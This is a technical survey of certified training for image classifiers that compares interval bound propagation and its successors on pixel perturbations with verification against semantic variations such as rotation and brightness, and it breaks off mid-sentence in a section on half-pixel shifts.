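# Certified training of neural networks for semantic variations, compared with certified training for pixel perturbations

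## Adversarial inputs, certificates and semantic variations

Certified training methods train a neural network so that a program called a verifier can later prove that the network answers correctly on a given example and on every altered version of it within a stated set. Most of the research concerns images, and most of it considers tiny, independent changes to the pixels. A smaller body of work considers semantic variations, which are changes that people have a word for, such as rotation, blur or a change of lighting.

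### Classifiers and adversarial inputs

An image classifier is a function *f* that takes an image and returns one score per class. The image is a list of numbers, usually between 0 and 1, with one for each colour channel of each pixel. The scores are called logits, which are raw outputs rather than probabilities, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. If the logits are 4.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and lower for every other class, the classifier predicts "cat" with a margin of 0.3. Changing the image changes the prediction if another class then has the highest logit.

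Four labelled image datasets recur in this literature. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. Tiny-ImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel colour photographs in 200 classes. It derives from ImageNet, a far larger collection of full-size photographs, usually with 1,000 classes.

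An adversarial input is an altered input that the network misclassifies but a person would still classify the same way. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found hardly perceptible changes of this sort by searching for those that most increased the network's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, produced the best-known illustration. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled "panda" and moved each pixel value by 0.007 in the direction that increased the network's training loss. For this network, 0.007 is about one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image. The altered photograph looks unchanged, but the network labels it "gibbon", as shown in the copy of the figure in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

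Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with simple arithmetic. If a neuron adds up *n* pixel values with weights of average size *m*, and every value changes by ε in the direction that pushes the sum the same way, the sum moves by ε*mn*. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changes of ε = 0.007, each too small to see, move the sum by about 21*m*. Switching 21 values from fully dark to fully bright would move it as much.

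Rotating an image can fool a classifier without any fine tuning of the perturbation. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.62% accuracy on the original test images. They rotated each image to 31 angles between −30 and 30 degrees and counted it as correct only if the network was right at every angle. Accuracy fell to 24.71%. With one random angle per image it was 75.36%, so the worst angle does much more damage than a typical one. The loss of the image's corners during rotation does not explain the drop, because a network trained and tested on images with a wide black border, which keeps the whole image in the frame, scored only 12.44%. Larger models and datasets have not removed this kind of fragility. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that a shift of one pixel could significantly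 change what state-of-the-art models compute for about 40% of test images.

### Robustness as a statement about a set

To prove anything about such failures one needs an exact claim. Let *x* be an image, *y* its true class, and *S(x)* the perturbation set, meaning the exact set of changed inputs that the guarantee has to cover. The network is robust at *x* if

$$\text{for every } x' \in S(x): \quad \arg\max_j f(x')_j = y .$$

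Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, restate this as a minimisation, which is the form that verifiers work on. The smallest margin between the correct logit and any other, anywhere in the set, has to be positive:

$$\min_{x' \in S(x)} \; \min_{i \neq y} \; \bigl( f(x')_y - f(x')_i \bigr) > 0 .$$

The formula leaves *S(x)* open. For pixel perturbations the standard choice is the l-infinity ball, which lets each value move on its own by at most ε:

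$$S_{\text{pixel}}(x) = \{\, x' : |x'_k - x_k| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } k \,\}.$$

The ℓ∞ ball is a box with one dimension for each value in the image. On CIFAR-10 its radius is usually 2/255 or 8/255, which is two or eight steps on the 0–255 brightness scale.

For a semantic variation, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, start from a transformation *P* that takes an image and a few parameters θ. The perturbation set is everything that *P* produces as the parameters range over stated limits Θ:

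$$S_{\text{semantic}}(x) = \{\, P(x, \theta) : \theta \in \Theta \,\}.$$

The set of semantic variations of a picture contains every output of a transformation *P* as its parameters θ vary over a given range. For contrast *c* and brightness *b*, *P* replaces each pixel value *v* with (1 + *c*)*v* + *b* and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. For rotation, θ is an angle, and *P* computes each new pixel by finding the corresponding point in the original picture and blending the pixels nearest to it.

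The two sets differ greatly in shape. A CIFAR-10 pixel box extends a very short way in each of 3,072 independent directions, while the rotations of one image form a curve, with a single degree of freedom, that travels a long way through the same space. If a brightness shift *b* ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, every value in the image moves by the same amount, up to 25 steps of the scale. A pixel box big enough to hold these images needs ε = 0.1, more than three times the larger of the usual radii, and it also holds every noise pattern of that strength. Rotation can require ε near 1, because a few degrees can put a white pixel where a black one was, and a box that large contains practically every possible picture, including pictures of the other classes. A certificate for a small pixel box therefore does not cover rotations, and a certificate for rotations covers only rotated copies without added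 noise.

Both definitions assume that the true class is the same throughout *S(x)*, and no verifier checks this. The assumption is uncontroversial for a one-step change in brightness, but it can be false for a wide range of rotations, because a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9.

### Attacks, proofs and verifiers

A search for adversarial inputs can show that a network fails, but finding none does not show that it is robust. The 31 angles in the rotation experiment are two degrees apart, and the angles that cause errors do not form one continuous range, so the network may fail at an untested angle between two that it handles correctly. The result also depends heavily on the search method, and a gradient attack alone can make a network look moderately robust when other searches find many more errors. Engstrom and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network by combining rotations with shifts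 of up to three pixels. Following the gradient for 200 steps left 62.69% of the test images correctly classified, while trying ten random combinations per image left 20.13% and trying all 775 combinations on a grid left 2.80%.

Gradient attacks work much better on pixel perturbations, but they can still miss errors. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks with planted errors and kept the 206 errors that two strong attacks failed to find. One attack was projected gradient descent, which repeats the gradient step many times and here ran for 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. These networks are artificial and have very small inputs, so the results don't show how often strong attacks miss errors in ordinary networks. They do show that surviving strong attacks doesn't prove a network is robust. The same limit applies to adversarial training,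 which trains a network on the worst inputs that an attack finds. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, explains that the resulting networks usually resist attacks of the kind used in training, but that verifiers fail to certify them in reasonable time.

A certificate is a proof that the robustness statement holds for one particular *x*. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define two desirable properties of a verifier. It is sound if the network is robust at every input where the verifier answers "robust", and complete if it gives that answer at every input where the network is robust. An attack can serve as a verifier that answers "robust" whenever it fails to find an adversarial example. Such a verifier is complete, because a robust input has no adversarial example to find, but it is not sound. Soundness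 alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound.

Practical verifiers are designed to be sound first. The fast ones replace the exact set of possible outputs with a relaxation, a simpler set that contains it, and compute a lower bound on the smallest margin. If the true smallest margin is 0.4, a lower bound of 0.1 proves robustness, but with a bound of −0.2 the verifier returns "unknown" even though the network is robust. The fastest such method, interval bound propagation, is also the one most certified training relies on. To be complete, a verifier uses branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into smaller ones and bounds each of them again. Its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case, so even a verifier that is complete in theory will stop at a time limit with some inputs undecided.

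A verifier that is sound in theory can still give wrong results in practice. The planted errors exposed bugs in three established verifiers. One bug came from a shared software library that relied on an unstated assumption about a setting of averaging layers, and the verifiers built on it certified networks that contained known errors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of thirteen competing tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such case and solved 3,164 problems, while an unfinished new tool had 955 such cases.

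Szász and colleagues raise a more basic problem. Verifiers model a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network rounds, so the order of additions matters. In standard double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 as 1. They built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave under a particular precision or order of operations, and every verifier they tested failed to detect this. Failures on that scale require deliberate sabotage, but the verified model differs from the running one for every certificate of this type, pixel or semantic.

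### Deterministic and probabilistic certificates

The certificates described so far are deterministic: they hold with certainty for the given perturbation set, provided the code and arithmetic are correct. Probabilistic certificates rely on sampling and have a small, stated chance of being wrong. They come mainly from randomised smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over many random changes of the input. Yang and colleagues point out that, at the common confidence level of 99.9%, one should expect about ten false certificates on a test set of 10,000 images. They consider this unacceptable for uses such as autonomous driving, but it makes little difference when the aim is only to compare two training methods.

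### Clean and certified accuracy

Researchers judge a certifiably trained network by its clean accuracy and its certified accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves that the classification stays correct over the whole perturbation set. For example, if a network classifies eight of ten test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 80%. If an attack finds adversarial inputs for two of those eight, and the verifier certifies five of the other six but runs out of time on the last, certified accuracy is 50%. The true share of robust images is either 50% or 60%, depending on whether that last image is robust.

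Ladner and colleagues report results for a convolutional network trained for certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tested on 10,000 images at ε = 2/255. Its clean accuracy is 83.54% and its certified accuracy is 66.04%. For another 6.58% of the images, the verifier reached no result within 1,000 seconds, so the true share of robust images is between 66.04% and 72.62%.

Certified accuracy means little unless the perturbation set is stated. If one network has 66% certified accuracy for pixel perturbations up to ε = 2/255 and another has 66% for rotations up to 10 degrees, these figures cannot be used to rank the two networks. Each certificate is a proof about one test image, so how often a network will be robust on new images can only be estimated statistically.

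### The question of the set

Certified training uses *S(x)* during training as well as in the final test. The certified loss is the training loss computed on the worst outputs that the verifier's bounds allow over *S(x)*, so the choice of set affects the network from the first steps of training. Nearly all experience with such training comes from pixel boxes. All six networks in the 2026 competition's certified-training benchmark were trained and tested on pixel perturbations.

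This experience may not carry over to rotations or lighting. Engstrom and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against pixel perturbations, and its accuracy under the worst rotation was 20.98%, slightly below the ordinary network's 24.71%. This result is only a warning, because it involves adversarial rather than certified training and a single family of variations. When the set in the certified loss is itself semantic, the questions are whether a verifier can bound it tightly and quickly enough for training, how much the training reduces clean accuracy, and what the resulting guarantee covers that a pixel guarantee does not.

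## How certified training works against pixel perturbations

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on the training images. Most classifiers use a loss called cross-entropy. For an image *x* of class *y*, let $m_i(x) = f(x)_y - f(x)_i$ be the margin of the correct class over class *i*. Cross-entropy depends only on these margins:

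$$L(m) = \ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-m_i}\Bigr).$$

The loss is close to zero when every margin is large, and it rises as any margin shrinks. With two classes, a margin of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.47 and a margin of −0.1 gives 0.74. Certified training uses the same formula with different margins.

### The min-max problem

A robust network needs a low loss on every image in *S(x)*, so robust training looks for weights *w* that minimise the largest loss in the set, averaged over the training images:

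$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\, \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(m(x')) \Bigr].$$

Solving the inner maximisation exactly is as hard as complete verification, and training would require solving it for every image in every pass through the data. On CIFAR-10, 160 passes over 50,000 images would mean solving it eight million times. Practical methods therefore approximate the maximum.

Adversarial training approximates the maximum loss over *S(x)* from below. It usually runs projected gradient descent from a random point in the pixel box and clips any value that leaves the box. The resulting image, *x*<sub>adv</sub>, belongs to *S(x)*, so its loss can't exceed the maximum, but it may be much lower.

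Certified training approximates the maximum from above. A verifier computes a lower bound $\underline{m}_i$ on each margin over the whole set. Since cross-entropy rises when a margin falls, feeding it these lower bounds gives a loss at least as large as the true maximum:

$$L(m(x_{\text{adv}})) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(m(x')) \;\le\; L(\underline{m}).$$

The right-hand side is the certified loss. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that reducing it forces the true maximum to fall, whereas the true maximum can stay high if training reduces only the left-hand side.

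If the upper bound exceeds the true maximum, training penalises the network for outputs that no image in the set can produce.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps one interval for every neuron. At the input, the interval for pixel value *k* runs from *x<sub>k</sub>* − ε to *x<sub>k</sub>* + ε. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) uses two rules to propagate these intervals through the network.

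A linear layer computes *Wh* + *b*, where *h* holds the outputs of the previous layer. (A convolution is a linear layer too.) If the incoming intervals have centres μ and radii *r*, the outgoing ones have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r ,$$

where |*W*| is the matrix *W* without its minus signs. The centre moves exactly as an ordinary input would. The radius needs absolute values because each incoming value may sit at whichever end of its interval pushes the sum further.

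A ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A larger input never gives a smaller output, so applying the ReLU to both ends of an interval [*l*, *u*] gives the output interval [max(0, *l*), max(0, *u*)]. The whole calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice.

A network with two inputs shows both the method and its weakness. Let *x*₁ lie in [0.5, 0.7] and *x*₂ in [0.3, 0.5], which is a box of radius 0.1 around the point (0.6, 0.4), and let

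$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad m = h_2 - 2h_1 - 0.1 .$$

The centres of the two sums are 0.2 and 1.0, and both radii are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. So *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies in [0, 0.4] and *x*₁ + *x*₂ in [0.8, 1.2]. Neither interval goes below zero, so the ReLUs change nothing. For the lower bound on the margin, IBP combines the smallest *h*₂ with the largest *h*₁:

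$$\underline{m} = 0.8 - 2 \times 0.4 - 0.1 = -0.1 .$$

The bound is negative, so the verifier returns "unknown", but the point is robust. Because the ReLUs cut nothing off, the margin equals −*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − 0.1 everywhere in the box. Its smallest value is 0.1, at *x*₁ = 0.7 and *x*₂ = 0.3. IBP fails to prove this because it stores the intervals for *h*₁ and *h*₂ separately and ignores that both neurons depend on *x*₁. Its bound combines *h*₁ = 0.4, which requires *x*₁ = 0.7, with *h*₂ = 0.8, which requires *x*₁ = 0.5.

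The example uses a refinement from Gowal and colleagues, who merge the last linear layer with the subtraction that produces the margin. Without this merging, each logit would be bounded separately, which can give a looser margin bound. For example, the logits *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 0.1 and 3*h*₁ give the same margin, but bounding them separately gives at least 0.7 for the correct class and at most 1.2 for the other, so the margin bound would be −0.5 instead of −0.1.

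In a deep network, the slack compounds from layer to layer. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, found that most linear and convolutional layers multiply the interval radius by 10 to 100. IBP bounds are therefore useless on a network with ordinary training.

IBP bounds become useful because training changes the weights until the bounds are tight. If training lowers the weight on *h*₁ in the example from 2 to 1.5, the IBP bound rises to 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.1 and the verifier certifies the point. The drawback is that *h*₁, which is evidence for the other class, now counts for less on every image, including images that belong to that class.

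Certified training can fit a network's weights very closely to one verifier. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with IBP at ε = 0.3 and measured its verified error, the share of test images that a verifier can't certify. That error was 10.68% when IBP was the verifier and 65.26% when CROWN was, even though CROWN usually gives tighter bounds.

In most experiments, tighter relaxations have trained worse networks than looser ones, even though they penalise fewer impossible outputs. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) report in *CTBENCH* that the loosest relaxation, plain intervals, is still the most effective for training. They cite the explanation that tighter relaxations make the loss jump or react sharply to small changes in the weights, which gradient methods handle badly.

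### Mixing in the clean loss and raising epsilon

In the example, the clean image has a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47. The true worst loss in the box is 0.64, and the certified loss is 0.74. These last two are close only because the network is tiny. In a full-size network at the start of training, the certified loss can be very large, and Zhang and colleagues note that training on it alone often diverges.

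Gowal and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They mix the clean loss and the certified loss with a weight κ:

$$L_{\text{IBP}} = \kappa \, L(m(x)) + (1 - \kappa)\, L(\underline{m}) .$$

Training begins with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and gradually lowers it. A final value of 1/2 worked well on all the datasets tested. Training also starts with ε = 0, where every interval is a single point and the certified loss equals the clean loss. ε then rises slowly to its target, so the task gets harder in small steps. The final training ε can exceed the one used in testing, which sometimes improved results on new images.

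Later work kept the rising ε and added other ways to stabilise training. In 2021, Shi and co-workers introduced a way of choosing the initial weights that keeps the intervals from exploding from layer to layer. In De Palma's 2026 experiments on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training starts with one pass on clean images, raises ε over the next 80 passes, and continues with ε at its full value until pass 160.

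Several later papers dropped the gradual change in κ as unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues included it in the settings their automatic search could vary, and found that it mattered a great deal for both IBP and its successor, CROWN-IBP.

### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues designed CROWN-IBP to tighten the bounds without paying the full price of a tight verifier. CROWN works backwards from the margin and expresses it as a linear function of the pixels. Where a neuron's input may be negative or positive, it replaces the ReLU with one straight line above it and one below. The result is a guarantee of the form

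$$m(x') \;\ge\; a \cdot x' + c \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x),$$

and the smallest value of the right-hand side over the box is $a \cdot x + c - \epsilon \sum_k |a_k|$.

In the two-input example, no ReLU needs replacing, so *a* = (−1, 3) and *c* = −0.1. The function is 0.5 at the centre, and subtracting 0.1 × (1 + 3) leaves 0.1, the exact answer. Unlike IBP, working backwards keeps track of the shared *x*₁.

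Full CROWN repeats this backward calculation for the neurons of every layer, which is slow. CROWN-IBP uses plain intervals for the hidden layers and makes a single backward pass, for the margins. It then blends the two results with a weight β:

$$\underline{m} = (1 - \beta)\, \underline{m}_{\text{IBP}} + \beta \, \underline{m}_{\text{CROWN-IBP}} .$$

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the loss remains an upper bound on the worst case. Training usually moves β from 1 towards 0. This gives tight bounds early on, when intervals are loosest, and the easier optimisation of IBP later.

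In 2019, Zhang and colleagues used CROWN-IBP to cut the verified error on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 55.88% to 46.03%, a large improvement over IBP. The advantage has not held at every radius. When Mao and colleagues retuned both methods, CROWN-IBP certified 57.11% at 2/255 against 55.99% for IBP, but at 8/255 it was behind, with 32.59% against 35.28%. Kaulen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their search, where the best final β on CIFAR-10 was fairly high at the smaller radius and close to zero at the larger one.

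### SABR

IBP and CROWN-IBP both train on a true upper bound on the worst-case loss over *S(x)*. Later methods don't use such a bound. A certificate doesn't require one, because the verifier that runs after training covers all of *S(x)* regardless of how the network was trained. The training loss only has to produce a network that the verifier can certify.

SABR, from Müller and colleagues, runs IBP on a small box around an attacked point instead of the full box. It works as follows:

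1. Choose a fraction λ between 0 and 1 and set the small radius to τ = λε.
2. Attack the image to find *x*<sub>adv</sub>.
3. Move *x*<sub>adv</sub> to the nearest point *x*<sub>c</sub> whose box of radius τ fits inside the original box.
4. Run IBP on that small box and put the resulting margins into the loss.

$$L_{\text{SABR}} = L\bigl(\underline{m}[B_\tau(x_c)]\bigr), \qquad \tau = \lambda\epsilon ,$$

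where $B_\tau(x_c)$ is the box of radius τ around *x*<sub>c</sub>. In the example, an attack finds the corner (0.7, 0.3). With λ = 0.5 the small box has radius 0.05 and centre (0.65, 0.35), and IBP bounds the margin by 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0. For other values of λ the bound is 0.1 − 0.2λ, so it slides from the true minimum of 0.1 at λ = 0 to the full IBP bound of −0.1 at λ = 1.

Halving the radius of the interval entering a ReLU can more than halve the average radius of the interval leaving it. Müller and colleagues observed that most ReLU inputs in trained networks are negative, and proved that under this kind of imbalance the average output interval grows faster than the input interval.

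SABR relies on the worst images being close to the one that the attack found. It can miss a bad image elsewhere in the full box, as any attack can.

### MTL-IBP and its relatives

MTL-IBP reaches a similar compromise more simply, by adding the two losses with a weight α:

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = (1 - \alpha)\, L(m(x_{\text{adv}})) + \alpha\, L(\underline{m}) .$$

The paper that introduced MTL-IBP, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), calls a loss expressive if changing one parameter moves it continuously from the adversarial loss to the certified loss. SABR's loss is expressive, as are the losses of CC-IBP and Exp-IBP, two methods closely related to MTL-IBP. CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss, $L\bigl((1-\alpha)\,m(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\underline{m}\bigr)$. Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses, $L(m(x_{\text{adv}}))^{1-\alpha}\,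 L(\underline{m})^{\alpha}$.

The best settings depend heavily on the radius. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma used α = 0.004 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. The corresponding values of λ for SABR were 0.01 and 0.7. At the smaller radius, the training is therefore adversarial training with a small amount of IBP, which is enough because the IBP loss is so large when training doesn't limit it. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) plots this loss for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on a scale of 10⁵ to 10⁶.

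Such sizes can also make the method fail. The same researchers tried MTL-IBP on an 18-layer network, with the short schedule common in adversarial training, and couldn't get any appreciable certified accuracy from IBP bounds at 8/255. Either the IBP term made the loss explode or its weight was too small to have an effect. Exp-IBP, which damps very large values, reached almost 20% certified accuracy. Most work on certified training avoids the problem by using a shallower, seven-layer network called CNN7.

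### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks have better clean accuracy than certifiably trained ones and resist attacks better. Two methods from 2026 try to pass on some of these advantages through knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Both methods first adversarially train a teacher with the same architecture as the student, then freeze it.

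CC-Dist, from De Palma, has the student imitate the teacher's features, meaning the activations just before the last layer. Let *t<sub>j</sub>* be the teacher's feature *j* on the unaltered image. For the student, IBP gives an interval for each feature over the whole box, and CC-Dist shrinks that interval towards the feature's value at *x*<sub>adv</sub>, using the same α as in CC-IBP. Call the ends of the shrunken interval $\underline{h}_j$ and $\bar{h}_j$. The loss is

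$$L_{\text{CC-Dist}} = L_{\text{CC-IBP}} + \beta \sum_j \max\bigl\{ (\underline{h}_j - t_j)^2,\; (\bar{h}_j - t_j)^2 \bigr\},$$

where β is now the weight on imitation. The added term penalises the greatest distance between the teacher's feature and any value in the student's interval.

Over six training runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist averaged 81.59% clean accuracy and 64.43% certified accuracy, compared with 79.83% and 63.51% for CC-IBP. On Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, clean accuracy rose by 2.55 points and certified accuracy by 1.16. At 8/255, only clean accuracy improved by more than the variation between runs. The teacher for 2/255 had only 1.2% certified accuracy on the first 500 test images, so the student's certifiability came from the IBP part of the loss.

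Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, propose AD-CERT, which works on the teacher's predictions instead of its features. Let *p*<sub>T</sub>(*x*) be the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the classes on the clean image, and *p*<sub>S</sub>(*x*<sub>adv</sub>) those of the student on the attacked image. Then

$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}} = (1 - \alpha)\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_T(x) \,\|\, p_S(x_{\text{adv}})\bigr) + \alpha\, L(\underline{m}) .$$

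KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. This is MTL-IBP with a different adversarial term and the same IBP term. Melis and colleagues prove that the new term has the same gradients as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the true label. With the true label, the adversarial loss keeps falling as the margin grows. But if the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.2, the loss is lowest when the margin between them is ln(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25. Smaller margins plausibly make the loss smoother, although the proof does not show that this is why the method works.

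Distillation has to include attacked images. When Melis and colleagues dropped the IBP term and matched the student to the teacher on clean images only, the student's accuracy under attack at 2/255 was 30.72%, compared with 72.41% for the teacher. Matching the student's output on attacked images to the teacher's output on clean ones raised the student's accuracy to 73.62%.

It is unclear whether distilling a teacher's predictions or its features works better. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT, which distills predictions, with CC-Dist, which distills features, using the same code library, teacher and settings. At 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.20% of images and CC-Dist 59.80%. But those settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist averaged 64.43% in De Palma's own runs, so most of the gap probably reflects the choice of teacher and tuning. De Palma also tested a form of prediction distillation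 and found it worse than feature distillation. That version applied distillation to a blend of attacked margins and IBP bounds, whereas AD-CERT does not apply it to the bounds, which may explain why the two papers disagree.

### Current scores

Comparing methods across papers is risky because researchers tune their own method most carefully. CTBench, a library by Mao and colleagues, implements the main methods in one code base with the same CNN7 network. It also fixes faults in earlier code. For instance, batch normalisation rescales activations using statistics of the current batch, and some programs used different statistics for the clean loss and for the attack, so the two losses in effect came from different networks. With these fixes and better tuning, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rose from 52.85% to 55.99% for IBP and from 63.24% to 64.41% for the newer MTL-IBP, reducing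 MTL-IBP's lead from 10.4 points to 8.4.

Kaulen and colleagues went further in 2026, with an automatic search of 300 training runs for each method on each benchmark. The runs differ in how they trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy. For each method, the table shows the setting with the highest certified accuracy among those Kaulen and colleagues list. The CC-Dist figures are De Palma's six-run averages, and the AD-CERT figures come from Melis and colleagues. Rows marked "history" predate 2025, and all of them except SortNet come from Mao and colleagues.

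| Method | Date | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255: clean / certified (%) | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255: clean / certified (%) | Tiny-ImageNet, ε = 1/255: clean / certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 2026 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| CC-Dist | 2026 | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| MTL-IBP | 2026 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| SABR | 2026 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
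| CROWN-IBP | 2026 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| IBP | 2026 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| MTL-IBP | history (2024) | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| IBP | history (2024) | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SortNet | history (2022) | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |
| Adversarial training | history (2024) | 88.67 / about 0 | 78.71 / about 0 | 46.78 / about 0 |
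| Ordinary training | history (2024) | 91.27 / – | 91.27 / – | 47.96 / – |

At 2/255, the methods that combine attacks with IBP have certified accuracy eight or nine points higher than IBP alone, and clean accuracy at least ten points higher. Their certified accuracies differ from one another by less than a point. None matches the 66.04% certified accuracy of the network from the 2026 verification competition.

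Newer losses have improved certified accuracy very little at 8/255. All six results from 2026 lie between 34.41% and 35.84%, and the 95% confidence interval for CC-Dist alone is ±0.5 percentage points. The original IBP paper reached 32.04% in 2018. SortNet does much better at this radius but loses its advantage at smaller ones. It takes a different approach, using an architecture that guarantees no output changes by more than the largest change to any pixel value, so a large enough margin on the clean image certifies the prediction.

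On Tiny-ImageNet, tuning has mattered as much as new losses. AD-CERT reached 28.19%, above the 27.73% that Mao and colleagues had obtained with MTL-IBP, but Kaulen and colleagues raised MTL-IBP to 30.67% with a longer search for settings. Some of that gain may not carry over to new images. Kaulen and colleagues, like De Palma and most earlier authors, chose their settings by performance on the test images. When they chose settings on separate images for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, every method did worse on the test images.

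The zero certified accuracies for adversarial training are rough estimates, since Mao and colleagues tried to certify only ten images per benchmark, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. An adversarially trained network can be partly certifiable at a very small radius, as De Palma's teacher for Tiny-ImageNet had a certified accuracy of 17.4% on the first 500 images. The corresponding teacher for CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of zero on the first 500 images at 8/255.

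## Describing a semantic variation to a verifier

IBP and CROWN both begin with an interval for every pixel value. For a pixel perturbation, these intervals are exactly the perturbation set, so the verifier needs only an image and a number ε. No ε exactly describes the set of images that a rotation can produce, so verification first requires enclosing that set in a shape that the verifier accepts. If the enclosure is loose, the verifier certifies fewer images.

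Fast verifiers accept only convex shapes, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. The rotations of an image don't form such a shape. Averaging a photograph turned 10 degrees left with the same photograph turned 10 degrees right gives a double exposure, which no rotation produces. A pixel box is convex but, as noted earlier, far too large. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) found that, for changes such as hue and lightness, the same verifier could certify changes two to three orders of magnitude larger when they were described by their own parameters instead of converted to a pixel box.

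Some variations produce finitely many images, so they need no enclosure. Mohapatra and colleagues run the network on every whole-pixel shift, and on every position of a patch that hides part of the image. Angles and brightness levels are continuous, so they can't all be listed.

### The transformation formulas

Let the origin be the centre of an image *X* with *H* rows and *W* columns. The pixel in row *i* and column *j* then has the coordinates

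$$x_j = j - \tfrac{W-1}{2}, \qquad y_i = \tfrac{H-1}{2} - i .$$

To fill that pixel in the transformed image, the program applies the inverse transformation to its coordinates, which gives a point (*x′*, *y′*) in the original:

| Transformation | Parameter | Point (*x′*, *y′*) in the original image |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | angle φ | (*x* cos φ + *y* sin φ, *y* cos φ − *x* sin φ) |
| Translation | shifts Δ*x* and Δ*y* | (*x* − Δ*x*, *y* − Δ*y*) |
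| Scaling | factor λ | (*x*/(1 + λ), *y*/(1 + λ)) |
| Shearing | factor γ | (*x* − γ*y*, *y*) |

All four are affine transformations, which keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. Any chain of them is affine too.

The point (*x′*, *y′*) usually falls between pixels, so the program blends the nearest ones. Yang and colleagues use the standard method, bilinear interpolation:

$$X'_{i,j} = \sum_{n=1}^{H}\sum_{m=1}^{W} X_{n,m}\,\max(0,\,1-|y'-y_n|)\,\max(0,\,1-|x'-x_m|).$$

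At most four pixels have a weight above zero, because a pixel contributes only if it is less than one unit away in both directions. Points outside the original image have no neighbours, so they become black. A different rule for filling these points gives a different perturbation set.

Changing contrast *c* and brightness *b* leaves every pixel in place and changes its value *v* to (1 + *c*)*v* + *b*, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. A pixel's value therefore rises linearly with *b* until it reaches 1. Rotation is much harder to enclose than brightness because the value follows a curve as the rotation angle changes, with a kink wherever the point (*x′*, *y′*) crosses into a new group of four pixels.

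A certificate based on these formulas covers only the images they produce. A photo taken with a physically tilted camera will differ slightly from all of those images, because the camera records new light instead of blending stored pixels.

### A shift of half a pixel

Take two neighbouring pixels with values 0.2 and 0.8, and slide the image by *t* pixels so that the first pixel takes on part of its neighbour's value. Its new value is

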